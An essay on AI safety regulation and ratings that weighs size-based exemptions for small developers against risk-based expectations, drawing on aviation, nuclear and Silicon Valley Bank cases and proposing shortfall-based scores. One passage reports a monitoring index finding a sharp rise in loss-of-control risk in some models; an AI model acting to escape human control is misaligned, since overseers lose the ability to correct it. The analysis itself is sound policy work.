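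### Three replies to the charge

Amodei replies that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*. Its proposals do exempt smaller companies, and California's SB 53 exempts them from its heavier duties. A law can't price out a start-up that it exempts. Amodei's November plan would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next, which would set the leaders back most.

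Andreessen Horowitz also wants exemptions based on revenue, so the disagreement is over where to set the threshold. Appenzeller and Perault criticise a Colorado proposal to exempt companies below $5 million from some requirements, because many start-ups would still have to comply. They view a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold more favourably. At the revenue it was earning in August 2026, Anthropic would have been well below that threshold, so the exemption would have covered one of the richest AI developers in the world as well as start-ups.

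The firm's complaint about California's $500 million line is more reasonable, but still weak. It cites a company with few employees whose revenue reached an annual rate of $500 million about 15 months after it started, and says such a company would face the same duties as Google. But the law counts revenue over the previous calendar year, so a company that had just reached that rate would have longer to prepare. Once it was earning $500 million a year, the $10 million programme would cost 2 per cent of its revenue.

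Another reply is that chips and talent keep out far more competitors than safety rules do. Amodei says the computing power needed to train and run models naturally concentrates economic power, and that open models only partly solve this because they need computing power too. Andreessen Horowitz's own figures support him. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90 per cent of the cost of developing a model comes before the final training run. They put the full research cost of one small DeepSeek model at close to $1 billion, including work on the larger models it was built from. If a newcomer has to raise anything like that, the safety programme won't be its main obstacle.

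Still, a large barrier doesn't make a small one harmless, and the large one is shrinking for companies that follow the leaders.

Kahn is less worried. Restaurants have to follow food safety and labour rules, which are probably easier for chains to manage than for family businesses, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is a little too comforting, because restaurants are cheap to open and serve local customers, so new ones keep appearing. But it does make a fair point about priorities, since few people would abolish food inspections to help small restaurants, even if they accepted that inspections favour chains.

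### Exemptions distort competition too

Exempting small companies creates a different problem by making it potentially expensive to grow. Many duties under French labour law begin when an employer reaches 50 staff, and economists have found an unusually large number of French firms just below that size. Some of these firms could have grown, but hiring a fiftieth employee would have cost them far more than that person's salary. *More on SB 53* cites the French threshold as a warning that exemptions can reduce the number of companies that grow enough to compete with incumbents.

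The same could happen at $500 million in revenue. If crossing that threshold added $10 million in costs, a company that keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar as profit would need another $50 million in sales to make up for it, so it would make more profit at $499 million in revenue than at $540 million.

But an AI company is much less likely to stop growing at $500 million in revenue than a French manufacturer is to stop at 49 staff. A company that doubles its revenue every year, as Z.ai has done, would get from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks. Its investors would object if it turned customers away to avoid paperwork. California's heavier duties also cost much less than $10 million. The French experience is more relevant to rules that count employees, because a company can easily put off hiring one more person.

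An exemption may not help a small company win customers either. Websites dropped small suppliers after GDPR without any regulator telling them to, and Johnson and colleagues suggest they may have done so partly to limit their own legal risk. A bank choosing an AI model might think the same way. If regulators have checked Google's safety work but excused a start-up from showing any, the bank has another reason to choose Google.

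### Can a grade entrench anyone?

A rating could have the same effect as those websites' choices, since readers can avoid a company with a poor grade even though no law requires them to. But a good grade from an independent rater could also help a start-up compete for customers, such as banks, that know nothing about it and would otherwise probably choose a famous name. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* predicts that greater transparency will help competition for similar reasons. G42's high place in SaferAI's ranking could help it in this way.

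Much depends on how people use the grades. Suppose a government department refused to buy from any developer below a certain grade in the summer 2026 *AI Safety Index*:

| Minimum grade | Developers that could sell to the department |
|---|---|
| C | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| D | The same three and Meta |
| D- | The same four, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud |

A minimum of C would limit the contract to three incumbents. A small developer could hardly reach a C through inexpensive measures alone, because even Anthropic's grades for current harms, frameworks, governance and information sharing would average just under a C if it scored nothing for risk assessment and existential safety. A minimum of D would be much easier to meet, since Mistral could reach it by improving its documents and governance. The minimum grade a buyer sets could therefore determine whether the rating shuts small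 developers out or only makes them publish more.

Insurers could use a grade to set premiums. They have good reason to look beyond the paperwork, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an investigation costs about the same for a small client as for a large one, and is worth more to the insurer when the premium is large. Insurers might therefore investigate Google in detail but rely on the published grade for a start-up, even though a start-up's grade is more likely to reflect missing documents.

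Investors have shown little sign of caring about safety grades. The Future of Life Institute graded DeepSeek and Z.ai well below the leaders in December 2025. Within about seven months, DeepSeek had raised billions of dollars and Z.ai's market value had risen sharply. Poor grades clearly didn't cut either company off from money, though better ones might have brought in more.

Recruitment could matter more, because safety specialists are scarce and presumably pay more attention to safety ratings than most people do. If a low grade discourages them from joining a small company, the company has fewer people to do the work that would raise the grade. A large company with the same grade can offer higher pay to make up for it. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

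A rating would do most to entrench incumbents if lawmakers copied its rubric into law, because a company could then be fined for a gap that had previously only embarrassed it. Lawmakers and raters already ask for many of the same things, including safety frameworks, whistleblower channels and outside evaluation. Both draw on the same experts and on what the leading companies publish, so the overlap doesn't show that either copied the other.

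Safety ratings could entrench the largest developers in these ways, but there is no documented case of a government buyer, insurer, investor or lawmaker basing a decision on a developer's grade from the Future of Life Institute or SaferAI. These groups often make such decisions in private, so some may have used the grades without saying so.

### Do rubrics reward large companies' paperwork?

Even the leading companies got low marks from SaferAI and nothing better than a C+ in the *AI Safety Index*. If raters had simply modelled their rubrics on what the largest companies already do, those companies would have got excellent grades, so the raters evidently took their standards from somewhere else.

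A strict rubric can still suit large organisations better than small ones. SaferAI's criteria come from industries such as aviation, where separate departments take risks, check them and audit the checks. Similarly, an anonymous whistleblowing channel makes sense at Google, but at a company of 20 people everyone would guess who had used it, and a worried employee might do better to go to an outside body. A rater who looked only for a published channel would give the small company no credit for arranging access to such a body.

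Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for safety frameworks, system cards (reports on what a model can do and how it might cause harm) and regular reports on a developer's overall risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have published frameworks and system cards for years, so they would start with templates, experienced writers and lawyers who had read the previous version. A newcomer with the same safeguards would still have to learn the conventions of these documents.

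SaferAI reduces this problem by accepting more than one way to meet some criteria, and the Future of Life Institute does so by letting expert reviewers use their judgement. The reviewers seem to consider more than a company's published documents. They gave xAI an F after the scandal over Grok's images, even though it had published a framework and its system prompts.

Tests of the models give more mixed results. Mistral's results are broadly consistent with its documents, but Z.ai got a D- even though its model has an excellent record of refusing harmful requests. The low grade is partly fair, because anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing, but it may also partly reflect what Z.ai hasn't written down. A small developer that works carefully but writes little about it will lose marks for now. It would lose fewer if raters accepted a two-page note that named its tests, its limits and the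 person who can stop a release.

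## Should what a developer can afford change what is expected of it?

What a developer can afford should affect how much people blame it, how much help it gets and how much paperwork it has to produce, but not how safe a dangerous model has to be before release. A small company that can't pay to test such a model may not be at fault for lacking the money, but it can still choose not to release it. Aviation and nuclear regulators take roughly this approach. US bank regulators, by contrast, relaxed their rules for mid-sized banks, and people still argue about how much that contributed to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

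### The excuse of not being able to pay

The simplest argument for making allowances is that nobody deserves blame for not doing what they can't. Philosophers call the underlying principle "ought implies can". If the hypothetical developer B, which has 150 staff and one of the world's best models, can't pay for a $1.9 million human uplift trial, it seems unfair to mark it down for not running one.

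The principle is sound, but it excuses fewer developers than it seems to. B spends $300 million a year on research, and the trial would cost about 0.6 per cent of that. If B's managers say they can't afford it, they mean they would rather spend the money on something else. A shortage of evaluators is a better excuse, because even a rich start-up may find that all the competent ones are busy for months.

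The argument is also wrong about what B has to do. A sensible standard requires B either to run the trial or to hold the model back, and B can always hold it back. Being unable to afford the trial excuses B for not running it, but not for releasing the model without it, just as being unable to afford brake repairs doesn't excuse someone for driving the car.

Holding a model back could ruin a small company, which would seriously harm its staff and investors. Drug companies face the same risk. A company whose only drug fails its trials may have to close, yet few people would excuse it from the trials on the grounds that it has nothing else to sell.

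The choice isn't always so clear, because B has to decide how well to guard the weights before it knows how dangerous the model is. If B publishes the weights and someone discovers a new way to misuse them a year later, it would be unfair to blame B for not fixing a problem it can no longer fix, though people could still ask whether publishing them was careless.

The argument "make it safe or don't release it" also applies to rich companies. Nobody can yet protect a model from the most capable states, so if a model needed that much protection, developer A would have to hold it back too. Anyone who uses the argument only against start-ups is not judging developers by the risk of their models.

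### Blame and safety are separate judgements

How much blame a developer deserves depends on what it knew, what it could have done and how hard it tried. A good excuse reduces the blame but doesn't make the model safer, because safety depends on how likely the model is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be.

| What the developer did | Does it deserve blame? | Was the release safe? |
|---|---|---|
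| Could pay for tests, skipped them and released the model | Yes, a lot | Nobody knows |
| Couldn't pay for tests and released the model anyway | Less for skipping the tests, but still some for the release | Nobody knows |
| Couldn't pay for tests and held the model back | No | There was no release |
| Tested properly but missed a danger that nobody could have foreseen | No | No |

Courts sometimes separate the two as well. Legal Guide's *General Duties*, a guide to Irish law, describes a case in which defective equipment injured a worker. The judge found "no blameworthiness in any meaningful sense" on the employer's part, but applied regulations that put a virtually absolute duty on employers to provide safe equipment. Otherwise the worker, who had done nothing wrong either, would have had no remedy. The judge added that such an employer can often recover the money from the supplier. This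 approach works for one injured worker, whom an employer or its insurer can compensate, but it would not work for a pandemic.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) makes a similar distinction before anyone gets hurt. Operators of nuclear sites must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to ONR's guidance for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a risk can still be unacceptable after the operator has met that duty. ONR expects an operator to stop running an ageing facility that poses an intolerable risk, even if the operator has done everything the law requires, unless there is no safer alternative.

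Much of the dispute about smaller developers disappears once people separate whether a developer did all it could from whether its model is safe to release. B can do all it could and still have an unsafe model. Its effort is a reason to reduce a fine or offer it free testing, but the danger is still a reason to keep the model off the market. People who stress fairness to B and people who stress danger to the public could agree on all of that.

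They could still disagree about whether society should accept some extra risk in return for having more developers. That disagreement depends on what the extra developers would contribute and how much danger they would add, and has little to do with whether B deserves sympathy.

### What more developers would bring

If three companies controlled the most capable AI, the people running those companies, or a government that controlled the companies, would have great power over everyone else. Customers who objected would have no comparable alternative. Having more developers would spread that power. It might also produce more ideas about safety, since a small team can try a method that a large company's managers would not fund.

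Both benefits are real, but letting small developers skip safety work is a poor way to get them. Safety work costs little compared with training a frontier model, so excusing companies from it would bring few new ones to the frontier. A standard based on risk already requires little of companies with weak models. A developer without a safety team is also unlikely to contribute many ideas about safety. A government that wanted more competitors could pay for their safety tests instead of waiving them.

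More developers also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each developer has an independent 1 per cent chance in a given year of releasing a model that enables a catastrophe. The chance of at least one such release that year is about 2 per cent with two developers and 9.6 per cent with ten. If the danger comes from publishing weights, nine careful developers can't undo a release by the tenth, so the least careful developer in effect determines the risk for everyone.

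Someone who fears concentrated power enough could accept the higher figure, but only if they also think that excusing small developers does a lot to spread power. It probably doesn't do so at the frontier.

### Standards that companies ignore

Small companies may also give up on a standard that is far out of reach. If B would get an F with either SL2 or SL3 security, its managers may see no point in paying to move from SL2 to SL3. Similarly, a company can refuse to sign a voluntary code that it finds too demanding.

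This is a good argument for giving credit for partial progress, but a much weaker one for lowering the standard. ONR asks its inspectors to look for partial or alternative measures where an operator can't reasonably do everything, and operators may put in a quick fix first and a fuller one later. Neither practice makes partial work complete. B could likewise get credit for reaching SL2 while readers still learned that its model needed SL3.

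The argument also doesn't explain much of what smaller developers have left undone so far. Mistral and DeepSeek didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, which would have taken them a few days. A company that skips the easy parts of a standard probably hasn't given up because the rest is too expensive.

### Who pays for an exemption

People harmed by a model have no reason to care how many staff its developer had. A hospital that loses its patient records to a hacker is in the same position whether the hacker used a model from Google or from a start-up. If anything, the hospital is worse off if the model came from the start-up, because the start-up has less money to pay damages.

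That difference also weakens a small developer's reasons to be careful. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does $20 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. A $10 million safety programme would cut the chance to 1 in 4,000 and the expected harm to $5 million. Suppose also that a court would make the developer pay for the damage, up to everything it owns, and that A owns $15 billion and B owns $300 million.

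| Expected yearly cost | To everyone | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | $20 million | $15 million | $300,000 |
| With the programme | $5 million | $3.75 million | $75,000 |
| Saving | $15 million | $11.25 million | $225,000 |

The programme is worth its $10 million to society and just about worth it to A, but B would spend $10 million to save $225,000. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it will tend to spend too little on preventing a disaster that would cause more damage than that. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Excusing B because of its size would therefore remove the duty from the developer with less financial reason to act voluntarily. In practice, a victim might not be able to prove that a particular model was responsible, which would weaken A's financial reason too.

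An exemption could also shift dangerous work to exempt companies. A large developer might pay an independent start-up to train a risky model, or researchers who disliked their employer's safety rules might leave to start a company with fewer rules. There is no known documented case of either happening because of an AI exemption, so this possibility is a reason to design exemptions carefully but only weak evidence against having any.

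A developer's size makes no difference to the people its model harms, and neither do the model's benefits to other people, so a standard based only on the argument from harm would forbid almost everything. A small developer's model may help thousands of people for each one it harms. Society should count those benefits when it decides how much risk to accept, as long as it counts them equally for a large developer whose model does the same good.

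### Aviation: the same risk, with shorter documents

EU aviation rules known as Part-IS require companies to protect themselves against cyberattacks that could endanger flights. Since February 22, 2026, they have covered most of the industry, including airlines, maintenance workshops and flight schools, according to Mondaq's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity*. In non-binding guidance, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, encourages companies to take measures proportionate to the nature and safety risk of their activities, "irrespective of their size".

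Size does matter to how a company complies. EASA's *Part-IS proportional implementation* (2026), written for the national authorities that oversee these companies, sets out when a company counts as "simple" and may do things in a lighter way. Authorities look at three factors separately:

| Factor | What it affects |
|---|---|
| How much the company's work matters to safety, including the type and number of aircraft | How deeply the company must assess risks, and how sure it must be that its safeguards work |
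| How many staff, departments and layers of management it has | How formal its procedures and internal communication must be |
| How complex its computer systems are | How far it must tailor its risk management and its response to incidents |

A small workshop that maintains important aircraft could therefore write short procedures but would still need a thorough risk assessment. It could also give one person several jobs and hire outside specialists, though it would remain responsible for their work. EASA accepts one such combination only if an independent auditor does the yearly internal audit. That is stricter than the EU's Code of Practice for AI, which lets a small company rely on a periodic review by its own board.

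Developer B resembles the workshop with important aircraft. But an aviation authority can usually judge a workshop's importance to safety from the aircraft it services, before anything goes wrong. Nobody can be as certain about a new AI model, even after testing it. Aviation authorities also approve and inspect the companies they oversee, so they can notice poor work that a short document leaves out. A rater who accepts a short document from an AI developer usually has to take the developer's word for the rest.

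### Nuclear power: the hazard sets the effort

Nuclear regulators use a graded approach, which means matching the effort that goes into meeting a safety requirement to the risk. The IAEA, the international agency that sets nuclear safety standards, explains how to apply this approach to research reactors. These reactors vary greatly, and the smallest don't need a system to remove heat.

Regulators and operators first sort a reactor by how far its radiation could do harm: beyond the site, only within the site, or only in the reactor hall and connected areas. They then decide how much work it takes to meet each safety requirement at that reactor. A low-hazard reactor may need a much shorter safety report and fewer inspections. The factors they consider include the reactor's power, its fuel and how close people live to it, but not the operator's budget.

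The IAEA also says that nobody can waive a requirement altogether. A low-hazard reactor still needs a safety report, and some duties, such as building a strong safety culture, can't be graded at all. Developer C would do well under this system because its model is weak, but B would not.

ONR's inspectors ignore whether an operator can afford a safety measure and hold every operator to the same standard, whatever its size. They do consider what the measure costs, but they compare the cost with the reduction in risk. The operator can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to that reduction.

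No law defines "grossly", but a former head of Britain's health and safety regulator suggested that the cost might have to be about twice the benefit for low risks to the public and about ten times the benefit for higher ones. In the invented example above, the safety programme reduced expected harm by $15 million a year, so A and B would each have to pay up to $30 million for it if the risk were low and up to $150 million if it were higher. Neither would have to spend $10 million on a measure that prevented only $100,000 of harm.

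ONR allows one small exception. An operator's lack of money can sometimes count as part of the time or trouble a measure involves, for example when the operator has to decide which improvements to make first. British employers with fewer than five staff don't have to write down the main findings of their risk assessments, which is another relief from paperwork.

Some of ONR's security guidance defines small operators by hazard. In the *Guide for smaller dutyholders to the application of the Security Assessment Principles*, a small operator is typically one that holds only Category IV nuclear material, the least sensitive kind. A poor company with more dangerous material wouldn't qualify as small.

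The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. Engineers can calculate a reactor's power and fuel before anyone switches it on, whereas developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Nuclear regulators also have decades of accepted good practice, though ONR warns that such practice is only a starting point when a risk is new. An inspector who asked what an AI safety measure would prevent would often get answers that differed a hundredfold, so the test for gross disproportion would be little help in deciding whether to require it. Excluding nuclear companies is also easier to justify, because society has less to gain from dozens of competing reactor operators than from dozens of AI developers. None of these differences makes an operator's finances a better guide to its hazard.

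### Silicon Valley Bank

In banking, the US went further than aviation or nuclear regulators by relaxing substantive rules for institutions below a certain size. Congress eased the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018. The following year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, exempted all but the biggest banks from its strictest scrutiny, according to KQED. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups, collapsed after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits.

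Michael Barr, then the central bank's vice chair for supervision, led a review of what had gone wrong. The Federal Reserve (2023) announced its conclusions that April:

- the bank's directors and managers failed to manage their risks;
- supervisors didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew;
- when supervisors did find problems, they didn't do enough to make the bank fix them quickly;
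- the lighter rules, together with a less assertive style of supervision, made effective supervision harder.

Barr's team said that stricter requirements for Silicon Valley Bank "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

Others doubt that the lighter rules mattered even that much. The central bank's inspector general put more of the blame on supervisory staff. In *Silicon Valley Bank failure*, the law firm Davis Polk interprets the inspector general as blaming the relaxed rules only for weaker supervision that occurred while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

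Michelle Bowman, who voted for the 2019 changes and now holds Barr's old post, has called the collapse "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). The Federal Reserve hired a consulting firm, Starling, to conduct a second review, explaining in its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* that its own staff had carried out the first one quickly and with a limited scope. According to the initial findings, released in September 2026, the causes were a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and scattered decision-making, not deregulation (Law360, *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*).

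Those findings depend more on the earlier reviews than they appear to. Starling has so far mainly assessed the conclusions of three previous government reviews, as Campbell (2026) reported in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*. Senators had already said in a February letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that they feared the new review was meant to shift blame away from deregulation, and in a June letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) they asked about Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 changes. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, likewise holds the central bank's board responsible. Bowman is using the new review to help justify a restructuring of bank supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

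Nearly everyone agrees that the bank's managers and supervisors failed. The lighter rules probably made the bank less resilient, but nobody has shown that it would have survived under stricter ones, and most banks under the same rules did survive. The case is therefore a warning about exemptions based on size, but it is far from proof that they cause disasters. The warning seems most relevant to fast-growing companies. A bank, or an AI developer that doubles its revenue every year, can develop serious problems under light rules and outgrow those rules before anyone has looked closely.

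Differences between banks and AI developers both strengthen and weaken the case for ending exemptions for small developers. A bank's assets give a rough idea of how much damage its failure could do, so size is a more sensible trigger for stricter rules in banking than in AI. If size can mislead regulators even about banks, it is likely to mislead them more about AI developers. Governments also cannot recall a model's weights after publication, whereas the US government was able to guarantee Silicon Valley Bank's deposits within days. On the other hand, the bank had supervisors who knew about some of its problems but acted too slowly, while most small AI developers have no supervisor at all. Ending an exemption would therefore achieve little unless somebody also checked their work.

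## How could a rating take account of both resources and risk?

A rater can take account of both by expecting more protection for more dangerous models and letting a developer's resources affect only how it provides that protection. The result is clearest when reported as the gap between the protection a model needs and the protection it has. This is harder than marking everyone on one scale, because the rater has to keep measuring what each developer's models can do, and a bad measurement can put two companies in the wrong order.

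### One example, marked four ways

Suppose a rater gives the three hypothetical developers illustrative practice scores, on a scale from 0 (no safety work) to 1 (everything on the rubric). Developer A, which is large and has a leading model, gets 0.70. B and C have 150 staff each, and both get 0.35. B's model is as capable as A's, while C's is far behind. The rater also sets an expectation for each developer, which is the score it ought to reach.

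| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Expectation based on size | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score ÷ size expectation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Expectation based on risk | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Score ÷ risk expectation | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.875 |
| Shortfall (risk expectation − score) | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

A rater could use one absolute scale and publish only the practice scores, much as the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI do. This is simple, and no company can argue for special treatment. But B and C tie, although B's weak practices are far more dangerous. SaferAI's results have the same limitation. Stelling and colleagues gave Magic, Naver and Cohere 11, 10 and 8 per cent, and without knowing about the three companies' models, a reader couldn't tell whether any of them lacked protection it needed.

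Easing the scale for small companies makes matters worse, because all three developers then get 0.70 and the results no longer show the danger from B. The adjusted score does partly reflect how hard a company is trying for its size, so a rater could publish it beside the plain score, labeled as a measure of effort relative to size. Even then, headcount would be a poor basis for the adjustment, because B spends $300 million a year on research.

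If expectations rise with capability instead, B comes last. Several small developers have already accepted this principle for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' frameworks, including those of Magic, Naver, Cohere and G42, and lists capability thresholds among their shared features. These are the points at which a model needs new protections. Similarly, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* offers its list of practices to a very small number of leading developers and doesn't expect companies working at a lower level of risk to consider them all.

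However, dividing by the risk expectation gives C the highest score of the three even though it does half as much as A, so a reader might conclude that C has the best safety practices. Division also hides how far a developer falls short. A developer that does 0.5 of a required 1 and another that does 0.1 of a required 0.2 both score 0.5, but the first is missing five times as much protection.

Subtracting avoids both problems. B has the largest shortfall, at 0.65. A has the best practices but still has a shortfall of 0.30, and C is close to the level it needs.

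Investors already use ratings of this kind for environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. Sustainalytics' *Information Center for Issuers* explains that the firm assesses a company's exposure to these risks separately from how well it manages them. According to Morningstar, the final score is the sum of the company's unmanaged risks. It starts at zero and has no upper limit, and "high risk" is meant to describe a comparable amount of unmanaged risk at any company. MSCI's *ESG Ratings Methodology* (2024) also weighs management against exposure. These ratings show that the format is workable, but they concern financial risks to the company, whereas an AI safety rating is mainly about harm to other people.

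Morningstar describes its rating as a sum over separate issues, an approach worth copying. Suppose a developer should score 0.5 on both testing and security, but scores 0.9 on testing and 0.1 on security. Its average is 0.5, so it seems to have no shortfall. Measuring each issue separately shows that its security is 0.4 short, and extra testing can't make up for that because it doesn't prevent theft.

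### How much depends on measuring capability

C's good result depends on the rater being right that its model is weak. Here is what happens if C's practices stay the same and only the risk expectation changes:

| C's risk expectation | Score ÷ expectation | Shortfall | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.75 | None | Better on both |
| 0.4 | 0.875 | 0.05 | Better on both |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.25 | Worse on the first, better on the second |
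| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.45 | Worse on both |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Worse on both, and level with B |

C falls behind A when C's expectation reaches 0.5 if the rater divides, and 0.65 if the rater subtracts. A ranking based on the shortfall can therefore tolerate a slightly larger mistake in the expectation. If the rater can only place C's expectation between 0.4 and 0.6, it can publish a shortfall of 0.05 to 0.25, and C still ranks above A. If the range is 0.4 to 0.8, the rater can't rank the two and should say so.

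Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't settle what the expectation should be. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them between models, or decide how much stronger they should get as capabilities rise. The figure of 0.4 is therefore a judgement. A Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers, could make it less arbitrary. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggests this method for grading companies' frameworks, and it would suit setting expectations at least as well.

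### Separate scores for practice and remaining risk

A rater could also publish two scores, one for the developer's practices and another for the harm its model could still do with safeguards in place. B and C would again tie on practices, but B would score much worse on remaining risk.

Concordia AI, which runs a monitoring platform in China, already rates models by risk. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, it tests models from 15 developers for dangers in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It scores each model on capability and safety, then combines the two scores in a Risk Index. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas, while xAI's Grok models showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk.

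Concordia's results also show that an absolute practice scale can miss rising risk. Models that reason step by step scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. Over the year, the highest Risk Index on record rose by 17 per cent in chemistry and 50 per cent in loss of control. A developer could have kept the same practices all year and earned the same practice score while its models became more dangerous.

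Remaining risk is difficult to rate because the result depends heavily on which tests the rater chooses. Concordia found that open-weight and closed models were about equally safe, except in biology. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents. Both findings could be right, since they come from different tests more than a year apart. But a company that publishes its weights would look much safer on one than on the other.

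Combining the areas into one number loses information too. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on several kinds of severe risk. No model came first on more than two, and eight models led on at least one. A rater should therefore keep a separate score for each risk, so that good results on hacking don't hide bad ones on biology.

Two scores also let a company advertise only the better one. C could advertise its low remaining risk without mentioning that it does little safety work, and a company with excellent documents could advertise those without mentioning that its model is dangerous. Publishing the scores together would help a bit. Having two scores is most useful when they differ, as they might for Z.ai, whose model refuses most harmful requests although the company has published few safety policies.

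### Credit for the same safety at a lower price

A small developer may be able to get the same protection for less money, and a rater has no reason to mark it down for that. Stelling and colleagues accept outside evaluation in place of a company's own. On some criteria, they also reward outside auditing to make up for vague public promises, because auditors can check what a company actually does.

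Comparing a new model with older ones is another inexpensive way to assess its risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how a developer can infer a new model's relative risk by comparing its scores, for example on biology benchmarks, with those of previously evaluated models. The EU Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models uses the same idea. This method likewise suits C better than B.

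A developer can easily claim that a substitute method is equivalent to the usual one, but proving it is hard. If the rater is too generous, "equivalent" will come to mean whatever the developer could afford. A sensible rule would be to check whether the substitute can detect what the usual method can. A one-tenth share in a pooled human uplift trial would earn full credit if the trial included the developer's own model, since the evidence is as good as if the developer had paid for the whole trial. A study done entirely on computers would earn only partial credit, because it leaves out the laboratory work.

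### A grace period for new companies

New companies need time to hire people and write policies, so a rater might expect less of them at first. If it halved what it expected of B for 12 months, B's shortfall would be 0.15 in the first year and 0.65 in the second, even if the model and the safeguards stayed the same. Lowering the expectation would be a serious mistake if B published its weights during the first year, because they couldn't be recalled when the grade changed.

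A newcomer could also release several models during a twelve-month grace period. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2, a pace that would allow six releases in that time. Founders might even start a new company to get a second grace period.

Something like giving companies time has already been tried. In 2024, 13 developers without a safety framework signalled that they would publish one by February 2025, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. Stelling and colleagues later listed six companies that had promised frameworks and still not published them, including Mistral, MiniMax and Inflection AI. Some would probably have missed any deadline, but the lack of a penalty for missing this one can't have helped.

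A grace period makes more sense for paperwork than for testing and security, which a rater would expect from the first release. The rater could give a newcomer six months to publish a governance structure or answer a survey, mark its grade as provisional, and automatically apply the full standard on a fixed date.

### What a rater needs to run a capability-based scale

The rater first needs a measure of capability, and probably more than one. General indices usually agree on which models lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index and trailed it by three points on another. That difference wouldn't matter here because both models would get an expectation of 1. The choice of index matters more for models behind the leaders. The rater also needs tests of dangerous skills to catch specialised models that general indices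 could miss.

The next step is a lag rule, which sets the expectation according to how far a developer is behind the best models. Besides the one-year line that defines the frontier, Brundage and colleagues suggest a stricter line for the most advanced developers, who have released a model within three months of the best. A rater could set the expectation at 1 for lags of up to three months and 0.4 for lags of a year or more, with a steady decline in between. These figures are again illustrative, but the steady decline avoids a sudden drop at one year, which a developer could exploit by delaying a release for a few weeks.

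Under such a rule, errors in measuring a model's lag behind the frontier would affect its developer's rating. Estimates of GLM-5.2's lag ranged from 3.4 months to just under seven, depending on the test. The rule above would set expected practice scores of about 0.97 and 0.73 for those lags. A developer with a practice score of 0.35 would then have a shortfall of either 0.62 or 0.38. Both results are poor, so a careless company would rate badly on either test, but the choice of test could easily change its rank.

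The rule also needs to take past releases into account. The three-month line that Brundage and colleagues sketch applies to everything a company released in the past year and is based on how close each system was to the best at the time, so a company doesn't drop out as soon as a competitor overtakes it. The Future of Life Institute used its judgement to similar effect when it kept DeepSeek in its index for one more edition, even though DeepSeek had no top-ten model.

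A lag rule alone is weak because, as described earlier, an old model can fall far behind the frontier and still find software flaws that nobody has fixed. Stelling and colleagues similarly worry that standards could weaken across the industry if developers measure risk relative to their competitors. The remedy is to set a floor on expectations. Once a model has passed a fixed test of hacking or biology, the expectations for it in that area should not be lowered until there is evidence that defences have improved, however good newer models become.

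Grades also have to change when a developer's models change. Suppose C releases a model that matches A's. C's expectation immediately rises from 0.4 to 1 and its shortfall from 0.05 to 0.65, even though its practices haven't changed. A twice-yearly index could leave the old grade in place for months. For example, the Future of Life Institute published its summer 2026 grades in July, a month before Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

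A rater doesn't need to regrade everything after each release, which would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the timing of checks to how fast things change, with periodic reviews of governance and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. A rater could likewise keep the practice scores until the next full edition and update only the expectation after a release. It should mark the old grade as out of date until it has test results for the new model.

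Finally, the rater needs a default for models that nobody has tested. For example, the US and UK government testers' comparisons of lag don't include Mistral. Giving untested models a low expectation would reward developers for avoiding tests. It would be safer to start from an expectation of 1 and let the developer lower it with evidence.

Anthropic followed a similar rule with Claude Opus 4. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the company's tests did not show definitively that the model had reached a threshold for help with weapons. But Anthropic couldn't rule out that more testing would show it, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. A strict default needn't be expensive for C, because it can use cheap public benchmarks to show how far behind it is.

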